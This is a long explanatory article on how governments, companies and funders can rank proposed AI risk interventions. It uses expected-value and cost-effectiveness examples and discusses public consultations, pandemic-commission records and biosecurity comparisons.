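# How to Prioritise Among Dozens of Proposed AI Risk Interventions

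## What does it mean to rank AI risk interventions?

An AI risk intervention is a specific action by a government, company or funder meant to reduce a risk from artificial intelligence. Examples include a law that makes AI companies report serious incidents, a company's decision to test a model before release for its ability to help build weapons, and a foundation's grant to researchers who study deception in AI systems. The risks range from fraud and discrimination, which happen daily, to catastrophes that have not yet happened, such as a pandemic engineered with AI help. People have proposed far more interventions than anyone could carry out. Ranking them means ordering them by how much good each would do relative to the resources it requires, so that people with the money or authority to act know where to begin. Triage, a term from emergency medicine, means doing this quickly when there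 are many options.

### How long the lists are

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) lists 831 distinct mitigations, meaning actions that make a risk less likely or less damaging. The team, based largely at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), extracted them from 13 widely discussed documents dated 2023 to 2025, including government guidance, academic reports and draft legislation, and sorted all but 16 into four categories.

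| Category | Mitigations | Share | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | |

These figures show how often authors propose a mitigation, and they depend heavily on who wrote the documents. A guidance profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplied 203 of the entries and a British government paper another 170, together 45% of the total. Model alignment, the work of making an AI system act in line with human values and intentions, has only nine entries in the database, although a whole research field is devoted to it. Saeri and colleagues warn that frequency need not reflect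 importance, and they did not assess effectiveness, cost or how mitigations interact. They found no link between the mitigations and any particular risk in four of the 13 documents.

Frameworks also leave out much of what people do once something has gone wrong. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) started from 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found explicit responses in 6,893. About 40% of the labels they assigned to those responses fell outside the MIT subcategories. They added four categories, including legal enforcement, financial controls and "avoidance and denial". Not every response is an intervention, since denial hardly counts as reducing a risk, but fines and court orders plainly belong on a legislator's list.

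Many other proposed interventions are policies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, covers pauses in AI development, licensing, controls on computer chips, new national agencies and treaties. It lists eleven differently named schemes for an international AI research body alone. The review estimates that it captures at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions, and it presents the proposals "without comparison or prioritization". That is reasonable in a survey, but in advice to a government it produces a wish list, with no ranking, costs or statement of what to give up. One count of recommendations to the White House reached 4,784, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) had classified more than 1,000 governance documents by April 2026.

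### Risks, interventions and sets of interventions

"Prioritising AI risk" can mean ranking risks by how much harm they could cause, ranking interventions by how much harm each would prevent for its cost, or choosing several interventions to carry out together. People often rank the risks and assume that this also ranks the interventions.

Ranking risks by size does not rank the interventions against them, as an invented example shows. Suppose that AI-assisted bioterrorism costs society an average of £10 billion a year, counting the many years without an attack, and that AI-enabled fraud costs £2 billion. Officials have £20 million to spend. The best measure they could fund against bioterrorism would cut the risk by 1%, saving £100 million, while the best against fraud would cut losses by 20%, saving £400 million. The fraud measure would save four times as much for the same money, even though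 bioterrorism is five times the larger problem. If someone then devised a £20 million measure that cut the bioterrorism risk by 5%, it would save £500 million and rank above the fraud measure, although neither risk had changed in size.

Standard advice can obscure this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, cites the ISO 31000 risk management standard, which recommends allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. On the figures above, anyone following that rule would spend five-sixths of the £20 million on bioterrorism risk, regardless of what the money could achieve there. The rule is easier to defend when nobody has any idea how well the interventions work, because the size of the problem is then the only figure available.

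American environmental regulators faced the same difficulty a generation ago. In 1986 and 1987, about 75 senior staff of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared 31 environmental problems by the risk that remained after existing controls. They found that the agency's resources did not match the risks, and that Congress and the agency were giving most attention to the problems the public feared most. EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), a review of the exercise by the agency's scientific advisers, made two recommendations that can give different priorities when a serious risk has no good remedy. Its first recommendation was to target "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction", which means ranking interventions, while its fifth was to focus the budget on problems that "pose the most serious risks", which means ranking the risks themselves. The Illinois Municipal Review (1990) reported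 that the reformers wanted the "biggest payoff", which depended on how feasible and costly the fixes were as well as on how bad the problem was.

Choosing a set of interventions is harder still, because they overlap. Suppose that companies which make DNA to order screen their customers and so stop half of all dangerous orders. A second check that would also stop half on its own, and that worked independently of the first, would stop half of the remainder and bring the total to 75%. An equally effective check that relied on the same customer records might stop exactly the same orders and add nothing. The two possible second checks would get the same score if each were assessed in isolation. The top four interventions on a ranked list may therefore make a poor portfolio, or set chosen together, because a portfolio has to allow for how its members support or duplicate one another. *A Biosafety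 Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, takes this approach. It proposes a portfolio of measures with laboratory safety as the base of a layered defence, and marks four for early action. One would make biosafety certification or similar assurances a condition of access to AI models with high-risk biological capabilities.

### Who ranks, and what they are short of

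The right ranking depends on who is choosing. A legislator spends little money proposing a bill but uses up committee time and political support, which both run out quickly. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes legislators who face a vast number of bills and conflicting expert testimony with no standard method of comparison.

Regulators are usually short of skilled officials and legal authority. *Reducing Risk* noted that statutes largely determined the EPA's budget priorities, so the agency could apply a ranking only within its remaining discretion. According to *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), AI regulators must choose among a "myriad" of options while most resources are scarce. *Worst Things First?*, a book on the environmental dispute, reports that government agencies typically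 lack an explicit method for setting priorities.

A funder has money but may lack capable people to give it to. An AI company is short of engineers' time, computing power and weeks before a release, and competitors will use those weeks if it does not.

A mandatory testing regime can look cheap to the foundation that pays two salaries to draft the bill but very expensive to the regulator that must hire the testers. Long lists of interventions rarely account for this difference. In their mitigation scan, Saeri and colleagues found that the documents mostly address organisations that develop or deploy the most capable AI systems and offer less that regulators, purchasers or users can act on.

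### The usual criteria

Size of effect is the harm an intervention would prevent if it worked as intended. Cost is everything people give up for it, including time and the effort of complying; *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) counts administrative expense, technical infrastructure, workforce needs and burdens on the regulated companies. Chance of adoption is the probability that the people with authority will approve the intervention and carry it out, since even an excellent treaty prevents no harm if nobody signs it. Neglectedness is how little others are already doing.

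Speed is how soon an intervention takes effect, which matters most when the risk is close. Side effects are an intervention's harms and benefits other than its effect on the target risk, as when a strict rule drives companies to a country with looser rules. Reversibility is how easily a government or company can undo the intervention if it turns out badly.

Speed and reversibility matter because of a problem that Carvão and colleagues take from the technology scholar David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, intervention is possible but the technology's impacts are uncertain. By the time the impacts are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. Waiting for good evidence therefore makes intervention harder, so a measure that a government can adopt early and easily withdraw deserves some credit for that.

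Analysts find size of effect the hardest criterion to fill in, and two recent tools for comparing AI policies leave it out. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* has 25 criteria in five categories. In its "Effectiveness and Feasibility" category, effectiveness means readiness in design and implementation, and a high score "is not evidence that the policy caused an outcome". Carvão and colleagues score how strongly a policy emphasises each of five goals, such as national security or civil rights. Their scores can show a legislator what a bill is for, which is useful when there are hundreds to consider, but not whether it would work.

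### Marginal effect and expected value

Expected value is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Marginal effect is the difference that one more unit of money or effort makes, compared with what would have happened anyway. To combine the two in another invented example, suppose a funder is considering a £1 million grant to a group that campaigns for an incident-reporting law. The law would prevent £200 million of harm. It has a 30% chance of passing without the grant and a 35% chance with it.

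Expected value of the grant = (0.35 − 0.30) × £200 million = £10 million

The grant adds only five percentage points to the law's chance of passing, which are worth £10 million. Crediting it with the full 35% of £200 million would give £70 million, which is seven times too much because the law already had a 30% chance. Costs to other people also count. If compliance would cost companies £40 million, the law's net benefit drops to £160 million and the grant's expected value to £8 million. A second million might raise the chance of passage only from 35% to 36%, which is worth £1.6 million, not much more than the money spent.

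Neglectedness is a criterion because returns tend to fall as a field receives more money and the easiest gains are used up. A direct estimate of an intervention's marginal effect already accounts for neglectedness and the chance of adoption, so scoring them separately would count them twice.

With these numbers, the grant changes nothing 19 times out of 20. A funder who judged such grants by visible success would abandon most of them, including good ones. This problem is worse for rare catastrophes, because the event that would have shown a safeguard's value may never happen. Someone therefore has to estimate every figure in the calculation without waiting for results.

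### Four methods

Cost-effectiveness analysis means estimating how much harm each intervention prevents per unit of cost, so that very different options can be compared on one scale. For an unprecedented catastrophe, though, the ranking may depend on two or three guessed probabilities.

A theory of change sets out the steps and assumptions by which an action is supposed to produce its result. For the incident-reporting law, the campaign must succeed, companies must report honestly, officials must read the reports, and somebody must fix the fault. Writing these steps out shows where the intervention could fail. This doesn't rank interventions by itself, but it can rule out any that are missing a necessary step.

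When data are scarce, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured way to collect and combine specialists' judgements. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. In a conditional forecast, they estimate the probability of an outcome assuming that something else happens, such as the adoption of a safeguard. Both methods show what experts believe an intervention would do, which may differ from its actual effect.

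Analysts use red-team exercises and stress tests to find out what would defeat an intervention. A red team is a group assigned to find out how a plan would fail, often by playing its opponents. In a stress test, analysts make the assumptions or circumstances less favourable and check whether the plan still works. AI companies mostly use "red teaming" to mean testers trying to make a model misbehave, but here the target is a policy or safeguard as a whole.

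### Biosecurity as a comparison

Biosecurity, which protects people from dangerous pathogens that someone might steal, release or build, has faced the same choices for longer. *Catching Bugs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines the Federal Select Agent Program, the mainstay of American biosecurity regulation, for lessons about AI. It finds that the two fields share, to some extent, a shortage of expertise in government, risks that are uncertain and change quickly, and danger during development as well as after release. Two other similarities matter for ranking. The worst events are too rare for past records to show how often they happen, and some of the danger comes from adversaries who adapt, so a safeguard that has held for ten years may fail against the next attacker.

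Biosecurity has a much longer regulatory record than AI governance, and biology changes more slowly than AI. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) draws on decades of American regulation of biological research, including its mistakes: many rules applied only to scientists with government grants and left much of the private sector to voluntary commitments. These are differences of degree, though, because biosecurity also has trouble keeping up. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy research institute, warned that biological discovery was fast outstripping the international arrangements meant to contain it. American rules are also still changing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a 2025 executive order and a 2026 National Institutes of Health policy under which the government bars federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning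 experiments that can make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible.

The essay *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* goes further and argues that the differences between the two risks outweigh the similarities, so few lessons transfer directly, although comparison remains useful for analysis. This warning is sound for particular measures. An estimate of what laboratory inspections achieve cannot replace an estimate of what limits on access to AI models would achieve, because an inspector can visit the building that holds a pathogen sample, while a copied model file may be anywhere. Experience with the methods transfers better, because biosecurity analysts have long had to value protection against rare attacks by intelligent opponents with hardly any data, and AI analysts now have to make the same kind of estimate.

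## Why do governments receive wish lists, and what happens to them?

Governments rarely receive advice that has passed through any of these methods. In February 2025 the White House invited the public to help it write an AI Action Plan, a programme for federal AI policy, and by mid-March it had received 10,068 submissions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI tools to analyse them all and published the results in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). About 93% of the submissions came from individuals, most of whom wrote a few hostile lines, usually about AI and copyright. IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from the 721 submissions by organisations that it judged most likely to contain substantive ideas.

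That is only between six and seven recommendations per organisation, but an official who spent ten minutes on each recommendation would need about 20 weeks of full-time work. The White House published its plan less than 19 weeks after submissions closed. Infrastructure drew 1,129 recommendations, security 721, and the collection of evidence about AI risks 605, with some counted under more than one topic. Some recommendations worked against each other. On export controls, organisations asked for new restrictions on chips and more money for enforcement, but many also wanted easier licences for trusted partners.

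Counts of the submissions vary. IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, counted 755 from organisations. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort the whole set and discarded only 485 submissions for lack of policy content, whereas IFP considered more than 90% of those from individuals non-substantive. Carvão and colleagues also read 45 submissions closely. Technology companies mostly wanted American leadership, infrastructure and light regulation. Hardly any argued for safety measures, and the AI company Anthropic was the main exception. Civil society groups put more weight on civil liberties, creators' rights and reducing harm.

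IFP found that the developers of the most advanced models tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks altogether. An official could take such omissions as a rough sign of what a group considers least important, but could not tell from them which of its remaining requests the group would give up.

Canada consulted a small group of experts as well as the public, and still got a wish list. In 2025 its AI minister appointed a 28-member task force, whose members submitted 32 reports totalling 348 pages. *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*, an article on the technology news site BetaKit, described the result as a "sometimes conflicting laundry list". Daniel Debow of the advocacy group Build Canada wanted AI rules to stay "clear and lightweight", while Doyin Adeyemi of the University of Toronto wanted "no go areas" for high-risk AI, modelled on European law. David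 Naylor, also at Toronto, advised against new AI agencies, but Mary Wells of the University of Waterloo proposed an independent AI regulator, ombudsman or commissioner.

Nearly all the members agreed that Canada was strong in AI research but weak at turning it into businesses, and short of computing power. They did not agree on the interventions or their order. Jaxson Khan, a former adviser to the ministry, said in BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* that the "diagnosis is often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not".

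### Why submitters keep adding items

Broad questions invite long answers. In its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), the National Science Foundation, acting for the White House, asked for "the highest priority policy actions" but let respondents address any relevant AI topic, and named twenty, from computer chips to education. It limited each submission to 15 pages, but did not limit the number of recommendations or ask respondents to rank them.

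Narrower questions can draw complaints of bias. Canada's public consultation, which ran alongside the task force, had 26 questions on eight themes. *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, by the legal scholar Teresa Scassa, reports that a group of civil society organisations and individuals boycotted it, complaining, among other things, that the survey favoured particular outcomes. The questions also did not keep the volume down, as more than 11,300 respondents gave some 64,600 answers.

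The American request also mentioned no budget. When pollsters ask about public spending without naming a price, people tend to want more of it. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, majorities regularly say that the country spends too little on education and on health. Lobbyists may be more careful than poll respondents, but the Canadian reports show little sign of a common budget. Michael Serbinis of the health technology company League proposed three investment funds totalling $9 billion, and Natiea Vinson of the First Nations Technology Council asked for $5.2 billion to improve internet access. Most of the proposals in BetaKit's compilation include no figure.

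Adding an item takes the submitter very little work, and officials have to do the extra reading. Suppose an extra request has a 1% chance of success and would be worth £1 million to the group making it if it succeeded. On average it is worth £10,000, for perhaps an hour's writing. If all 721 organisations in the American consultation reasoned this way and added one item each, officials would need another 120 hours to read them at ten minutes per item.

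Game theorists call messages like these, which a sender loses nothing by sending, cheap talk. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such messages can convey less information the further the sender's interests diverge from the receiver's. Their result comes from a mathematical model, but the logic also applies to lobbying. An official learns little when a group calls its request "critical", because a group that cared only slightly could use the same word.

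Coalitions may also submit long lists because a member might refuse to sign if the others drop its demand, so the easiest joint text to agree on is one that includes everybody's demands. This is conjecture about the AI submissions, and it cannot be the whole explanation, because the Canadian task force members wrote separately and BetaKit still listed about three ideas from each.

There is better evidence that organisations want their own members to see them asking. The political scientist Kevin Hula interviewed Washington lobbyists for *Lobbying Together* (1999) and found that some groups join coalitions largely for symbolic benefits, such as showing members that they are active on an issue. A trade association would lose that benefit if it dropped its members' favourite request to focus on the others. In IFP's breakdown, professional societies concentrated on standards and healthcare, and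 universities on basic science. This fits Hula's account, but it fits equally well with the more generous explanation that organisations write about what they know.

Submitters may also fear that they will have no later chance to raise an item they leave out. This too is conjecture, though American law gives it some basis. When a federal agency writes a binding regulation, courts often refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised during the comment period, so lawyers learn to raise everything. That rule did not apply to the AI Action Plan, which was not a regulation, but many of the same people probably write both kinds of submission and may bring the habit with them.

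### The case for a long list

The best defence of long lists comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people in and around the US federal government about health and transport policy for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon found that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately. A big change becomes possible when all three come together in what he called a policy window. A disaster, a new administration or the scheduled renewal of a law can open one. Windows close quickly, so officials usually take up a proposal that already exists. On this view, a wish list gives officials proposals to choose from when a window opens, and its writers cannot put it in a final order because they do not know which window that will be.

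Vaccine policy after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 is an example. The Independent Panel's *Building on the Past* (2021), a review of earlier commissions on pandemics, describes two that called for about $1 billion a year to develop vaccines and treatments for neglected or epidemic diseases. In January 2017 governments, foundations and companies founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. The commissions may not have caused this, but proposals were available when money and attention arrived.

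A long list can also preserve disagreement. The Canadian ministry used several language models, with human checks, to condense the task force reports and public answers into a short summary. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) compared that summary with the reports and found that it left out most of the experts' disagreement over regulation. Some experts wanted rules quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and put Canadian companies at a disadvantage. Scassa called the result a "rather convenient consensus" around where the government was probably heading anyway. BetaKit noted that the summary didn't include how many people held any view. Readers could check the summary only because the ministry had published the originals in full.

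A submitter may not know the government's constraints either. Many organisations told the White House that the country needed a national privacy law, but IAPP reports that the finished plan contained no legislative priorities. An organisation that had strictly followed the instructions and submitted only its highest priority, a privacy law, would have given officials nothing else to use.

These are good reasons for offering many items, but not for leaving out costs or conditions. Submitters can state what each measure would cost without knowing what a government can afford. They can also say which measure should come first after an AI-enabled cyberattack and which after a fraud scandal, even if they cannot foresee the next crisis. The defence of dissent is stronger, because a single compromise ranking would hide a divided group's disagreements, as the Canadian summary did. Each faction could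 avoid this by submitting its own ranking.

### What became of the pandemic commissions' advice

Pandemic policy offers a longer record of what happens to such lists. The secretariat of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the World Health Organization (WHO) set up during Covid-19, examined 16 reviews by earlier panels and commissions, dating back to the 2009 influenza pandemic. The reviews had identified similar gaps. About half of their recommendations were "rather general", such as "strengthening WHO", which made it hard to tell whether anyone had carried them out. The secretariat concluded that governments and international bodies had fully implemented only a minor part of the recommendations. They had had little time to act on some of them, since about a third of the reviews had appeared since 2019 or were available only in interim form.

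The recommendations that did succeed had four things in common:

- A crisis, such as the Ebola epidemic, gave them momentum.
- Politicians were paying more attention to health security as a result.
- More money became available.
- The recommendations avoided long and difficult negotiations, for instance by leaving the International Health Regulations, the binding international rules on outbreaks, as they were.

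A commission can influence only the last of these four factors, because it cannot create a crisis, and the attention and money tend to follow one. None of the four concerns how many lives a recommendation would save.

The secretariat looked for what the successes had in common but did not report how many of the failures had it too. That weakens the finding, because Ebola gave momentum to the advice governments ignored as well as the advice they took. Adopted advice did not always work, either. The World Bank quickly created an emergency fund to help poor countries through pandemics, but the secretariat judged that the fund "did not fulfill its promises" when Covid-19 came.

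The Panel then issued recommendations of its own, in May 2021, as a package to adopt whole. Three years later its former co-chairs graded the results. Clark and Sirleaf (2024), in *No Time to Gamble*, marked 29 lines of recommendations by colour:

| Grade | Meaning | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Good or substantial progress | 2 |
| Yellow | Some or notable progress | 6 |
| Between yellow and orange | | 1 |
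| Orange | Limited progress | 9 |
| Red | No progress, or worsening | 8 |
| Unknown | Too little information | 3 |

Momentum for reform was strong, since Covid-19 and its effects had caused an estimated 28 million or more excess deaths. One of the two green grades went to new targets for national preparedness, which WHO could write by itself. The other went to WHO's power to publish information about a dangerous outbreak without the affected country's permission, which required governments to negotiate amendments to the International Health Regulations. The earlier successes had avoided that negotiation. Difficult reforms are therefore possible after a large enough disaster, but three years later most of the package had made little or no progress.

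Clark and Sirleaf's grades may be harsh, because they were grading the response to their own advice and wanted faster action. They also conceded that three years is a short time in international negotiations. WHO's member states adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after the grading.

### Which AI proposals governments adopted

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan contains more than 90 policy actions according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025), and 103 according to Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Either way, that is roughly one action for every 50 recommendations that IFP found in the submissions.

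Some parts of the plan owed more to the administration's existing views than to the comments, so officials were not simply choosing the best 2%. IAPP compared the plan with the comments from organisations and found that some popular requests had succeeded, including AI education, investment in data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and companies. But opposing "woke AI" became a prominent part of the plan although few organisations had made it a priority, and three of the most common requests were missing: guidance on copyright, a national privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI.

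Repeating a concern counted for little, as the example of copyright shows. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who wrote in were worried about copyright, but the plan does not mention it. President Trump did raise it when he announced the plan, but he argued that enforcement should not go so far that it holds back innovation.

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), which the innovation ministry (ISED) published in June, includes several ideas that task force members had proposed. Two members had suggested ambitious national projects, and the strategy includes an AI Missions Program, starting with $200 million for health. It also promises new laws on privacy and online safety, and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to study risks and evaluate models. Its actions on safety do not include an independent AI regulator or the "no go areas" for high-risk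 AI. In his foreword, the minister called the strategy "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". The 64,600 answers he could draw on were unranked, so a minister could have said the same about many different strategies.

Governments seem better at carrying out lists they have chosen themselves. The US plan has no legal force, but the president signed three binding executive orders to carry out parts of it. A year later, GovCIO's *One Year Later* reported that several of the plan's recommendations had become working federal programmes. In Britain, the technology ministry DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report says that the government met its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 actions within a year. The ministry was assessing its own work, and a government can pick actions it already expects to complete. A high completion rate therefore reveals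 little about whether they were the most valuable actions available.

Two measures outside these national plans matter more for safeguards against severe risks. The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. The table compares these two measures with the national plans on three safeguards that appeared repeatedly in the American submissions. Outside testing and incident reporting also do well in expert surveys.

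| Safeguard | US AI Action Plan | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | Canada's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by outsiders | Government evaluations, with no duty on companies | Expected for models with systemic risk, with exceptions | No duty, but companies must disclose what part outsiders played | Government evaluations |
| Reporting serious incidents | No duty on companies | Yes | Yes | An aim, with no duty among the safety actions |
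| Protecting model files from theft | Government help for companies | Yes | Companies must publish their practices | Cooperation with AI companies on cyber threats |

Incident reporting got furthest, becoming a legal duty in California and a commitment under the EU code. Compulsory outside audits met more resistance, and California's legislators removed them from SB 53 before the final vote. As happened with the pandemic commissions, the measure with less opposition went through. It may not have been the more useful one, because an incident report arrives only after something has gone wrong.

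No single AI disaster produced either measure. The AI Act called for the EU code, and European legislators had added rules for general-purpose models to the Act largely in response to the rapid progress of systems such as ChatGPT. In California, the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, which SB 53 then drew on. Kingdon's theory fits both cases, since legislation and political compromise can open a window just as a catastrophe can. A change of president opened the window for the US Action Plan.

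Events can also push a government away from its own list. In July 2026, a year after the government published the plan it had drawn from thousands of suggestions, *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) reported that AI systems had made major leaps in cyber and autonomous capabilities. The article said the plan's emphasis on national security now looked prescient, but the White House's approach to security vulnerabilities "has veered from that policy document".

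Timing and political fit therefore explain what governments adopted much better than ranking does. But hardly anyone had asked submitters to rank, so this does not show that ranking is useless. A fair test would compare ranked and unranked submissions to the same consultation, which neither IFP nor IAPP did. Until someone does, the strongest argument for ranking in advance is that officials have little time to act. Those with only a few weeks will choose from the proposals in front of them, and if nobody has already estimated which would prevent the most harm, they are unlikely to have time to do it themselves.

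## How does cost-effectiveness analysis rank interventions against rare catastrophes?

Cost-effectiveness analysis is the most direct way to make that estimate in advance. For vaccination or road safety, past experience supplies most of the figures required. A catastrophe that has never happened supplies none, so an analyst has to break the question into parts and estimate each one:

Harm averted per dollar = (annual chance of catastrophe × share of risk removed × added chance of adoption × harm × years of effect) ÷ cost

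- **Annual chance of catastrophe** is the probability that it happens in any one year without the intervention.
- **Share of risk removed** is the fraction of that probability that the intervention would eliminate once in force.
- **Added chance of adoption** is how much the spending raises the probability that the intervention comes into force, in percentage points.
- **Harm** is the damage the catastrophe would do, in deaths, years of life or money.
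- **Years of effect** is how long the protection lasts before the law lapses, technology overtakes it, or someone else would have introduced it anyway.
- **Cost** is what the funder spends and, in a full analysis, what everyone else gives up too.

In an invented example, a funder is considering a $10 million campaign for a law that restricts access to AI models that can help design a pathogen. Each year there is a 0.5% chance of an engineered epidemic that would kill 100,000 people. The law would remove 10% of that risk for 10 years, and the campaign would raise the law's chance of passing by 5 percentage points.

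0.005 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 100,000 × 10 = 25 expected lives

$10 million ÷ 25 = $400,000 per life

The figure of 25 lives saved is an average. The campaign has about one chance in 4,000 of preventing an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people, and otherwise it saves no one.

The funder could probably pin down the cost, but not the share of risk removed or the added chance of adoption. This is the cost per life when those two figures vary and the others stay the same:

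| Share of risk removed | Adoption gain of 0.5 points | Adoption gain of 5 points | Adoption gain of 12.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $40 million | $4 million | $1.6 million |
| 10% | $4 million | $400,000 | $160,000 |
| 30% | $1.3 million | $133,000 | $53,000 |

The highest figure is 750 times the lowest. If the alternative is a stockpile of protective masks that reliably saves lives at $1 million per life, the campaign ranks above the masks in four of the nine cases and below them in five. If the alternative were another campaign with an equally wide range, their ranking would depend mostly on which analyst had been more optimistic.

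Some of the uncertainty doesn't affect the ranking, though. If the annual chance of the epidemic were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, every intervention against it would cost ten times as much per life saved, but their order would stay the same. Changing the estimated death toll would also leave the order unchanged. Someone choosing between two safeguards against the same catastrophe therefore mostly needs to know how well each works, how likely it is to be adopted and what it costs. The probability of the catastrophe matters for comparing safeguards against different risks and for deciding how much to spend in total.

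### Comparing small attacks with extinction

In one of the best-known calculations of this kind, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, 2017) asked whether biosecurity money does more good against small, fairly frequent attacks or against a very unlikely one that would end humanity. Their formula for the cost of saving a year of life is C ÷ (N × L × R), where C is the cost, N the number of events expected in a century, L the years of life lost in each, and R the share of the risk removed.

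Millett and Snyder-Beattie priced one package of measures, which would bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards for about $250 billion over a century. The World Bank had estimated that such standards would prevent at least 20% of pandemics, and they assumed the same reduction for deaths from bioterrorism and biological warfare. They assumed only a 1% reduction in extinction risk, because an attacker would probably design the pathogen to defeat medical countermeasures.

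They estimated the probability of extinction in three ways. The first used a survey at a 2008 conference, where the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. For the second, they started with the risk of accidents and misuse in research on enhanced pathogens, and assumed that one in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they called "somewhat arbitrary". For the third, they extended the statistical pattern of deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks to events that kill more than 5 billion people.

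| Threat | Events expected per century | Cost per year of life saved | Same, discounting the future at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident (1–10 deaths) | 100 | $25m–$250m | |
| Event (100–1,000 deaths) | 10 | $2.5m–$25m | |
| Disaster (10,000–100,000 deaths) | 1 | $250,000–$2.5m | |
| Extinction, from the survey | 0.0005–0.02 | $0.13–$5 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Extinction, from research risks | 0.0000016–0.00008 | $31–$1,600 | $330,000–$16m |
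| Extinction, from past attacks and wars | 0.00005–0.00014 | $18–$50 | $190,000–$500,000 |

The estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of more than 12,000, yet in the undiscounted column extinction risk is always at least 100 times cheaper to reduce, because L is so large. Extinction would eliminate about 10 million billion years of life, assuming that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any time for the next 1.6 million years.

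The ranking depends more than it seems to on the assumption that better health systems cut the risk of extinction by 1%, a figure no experiment could distinguish from 0.005%. If the reduction were 0.005%, the least favourable estimate would rise to about $320,000 per year of life, within the range for disasters.

This ranking compares threats, with the same package of measures applied to each. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also suggested specific interventions, such as contingency plans for the worst cases and more staff for the three-person office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, but they did not estimate what either would save. They advised funding more research on the risks before committing large sums.

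### Analyses that justify a budget

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for road and environmental rules, leaving distant generations out of the calculation. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to get a 17% chance of such a catastrophe in the next century, or about 1.85% in the next decade.

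They then list measures the US government could take, including prototype vaccines, a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. Together, these measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they judge that the decade's risk would fall by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, that saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is still more than the cost. If the risk instead falls by 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, and the calculation uses the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

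The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a great many worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the suite of measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. The claim is modest, but on their most cautious assumptions the suite's costs would exceed its benefits if the reduction were below about 0.06 points.

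Even if the claim is right, it doesn't show which measures to fund first. Their itemised costs come to about $320 billion, including $176 billion for biodefence, $122 billion for wastewater monitoring and only $10 billion for AI safety and governance. If the AI work produced all of the reduction in risk, the suite would still pass the test, but about 97% of the money would be wasted. They also test the pandemic measures separately, against a repeat of Covid-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost. This evidence is stronger because pandemics of that size have happened, but it still covers several measures at once.

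In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) models a society that can consume its income or spend some of it on lowering a one-time risk of extinction from AI. The best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of how strongly the risk responds to spending, the size of the risk, and the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With low values for all three, the ratio is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

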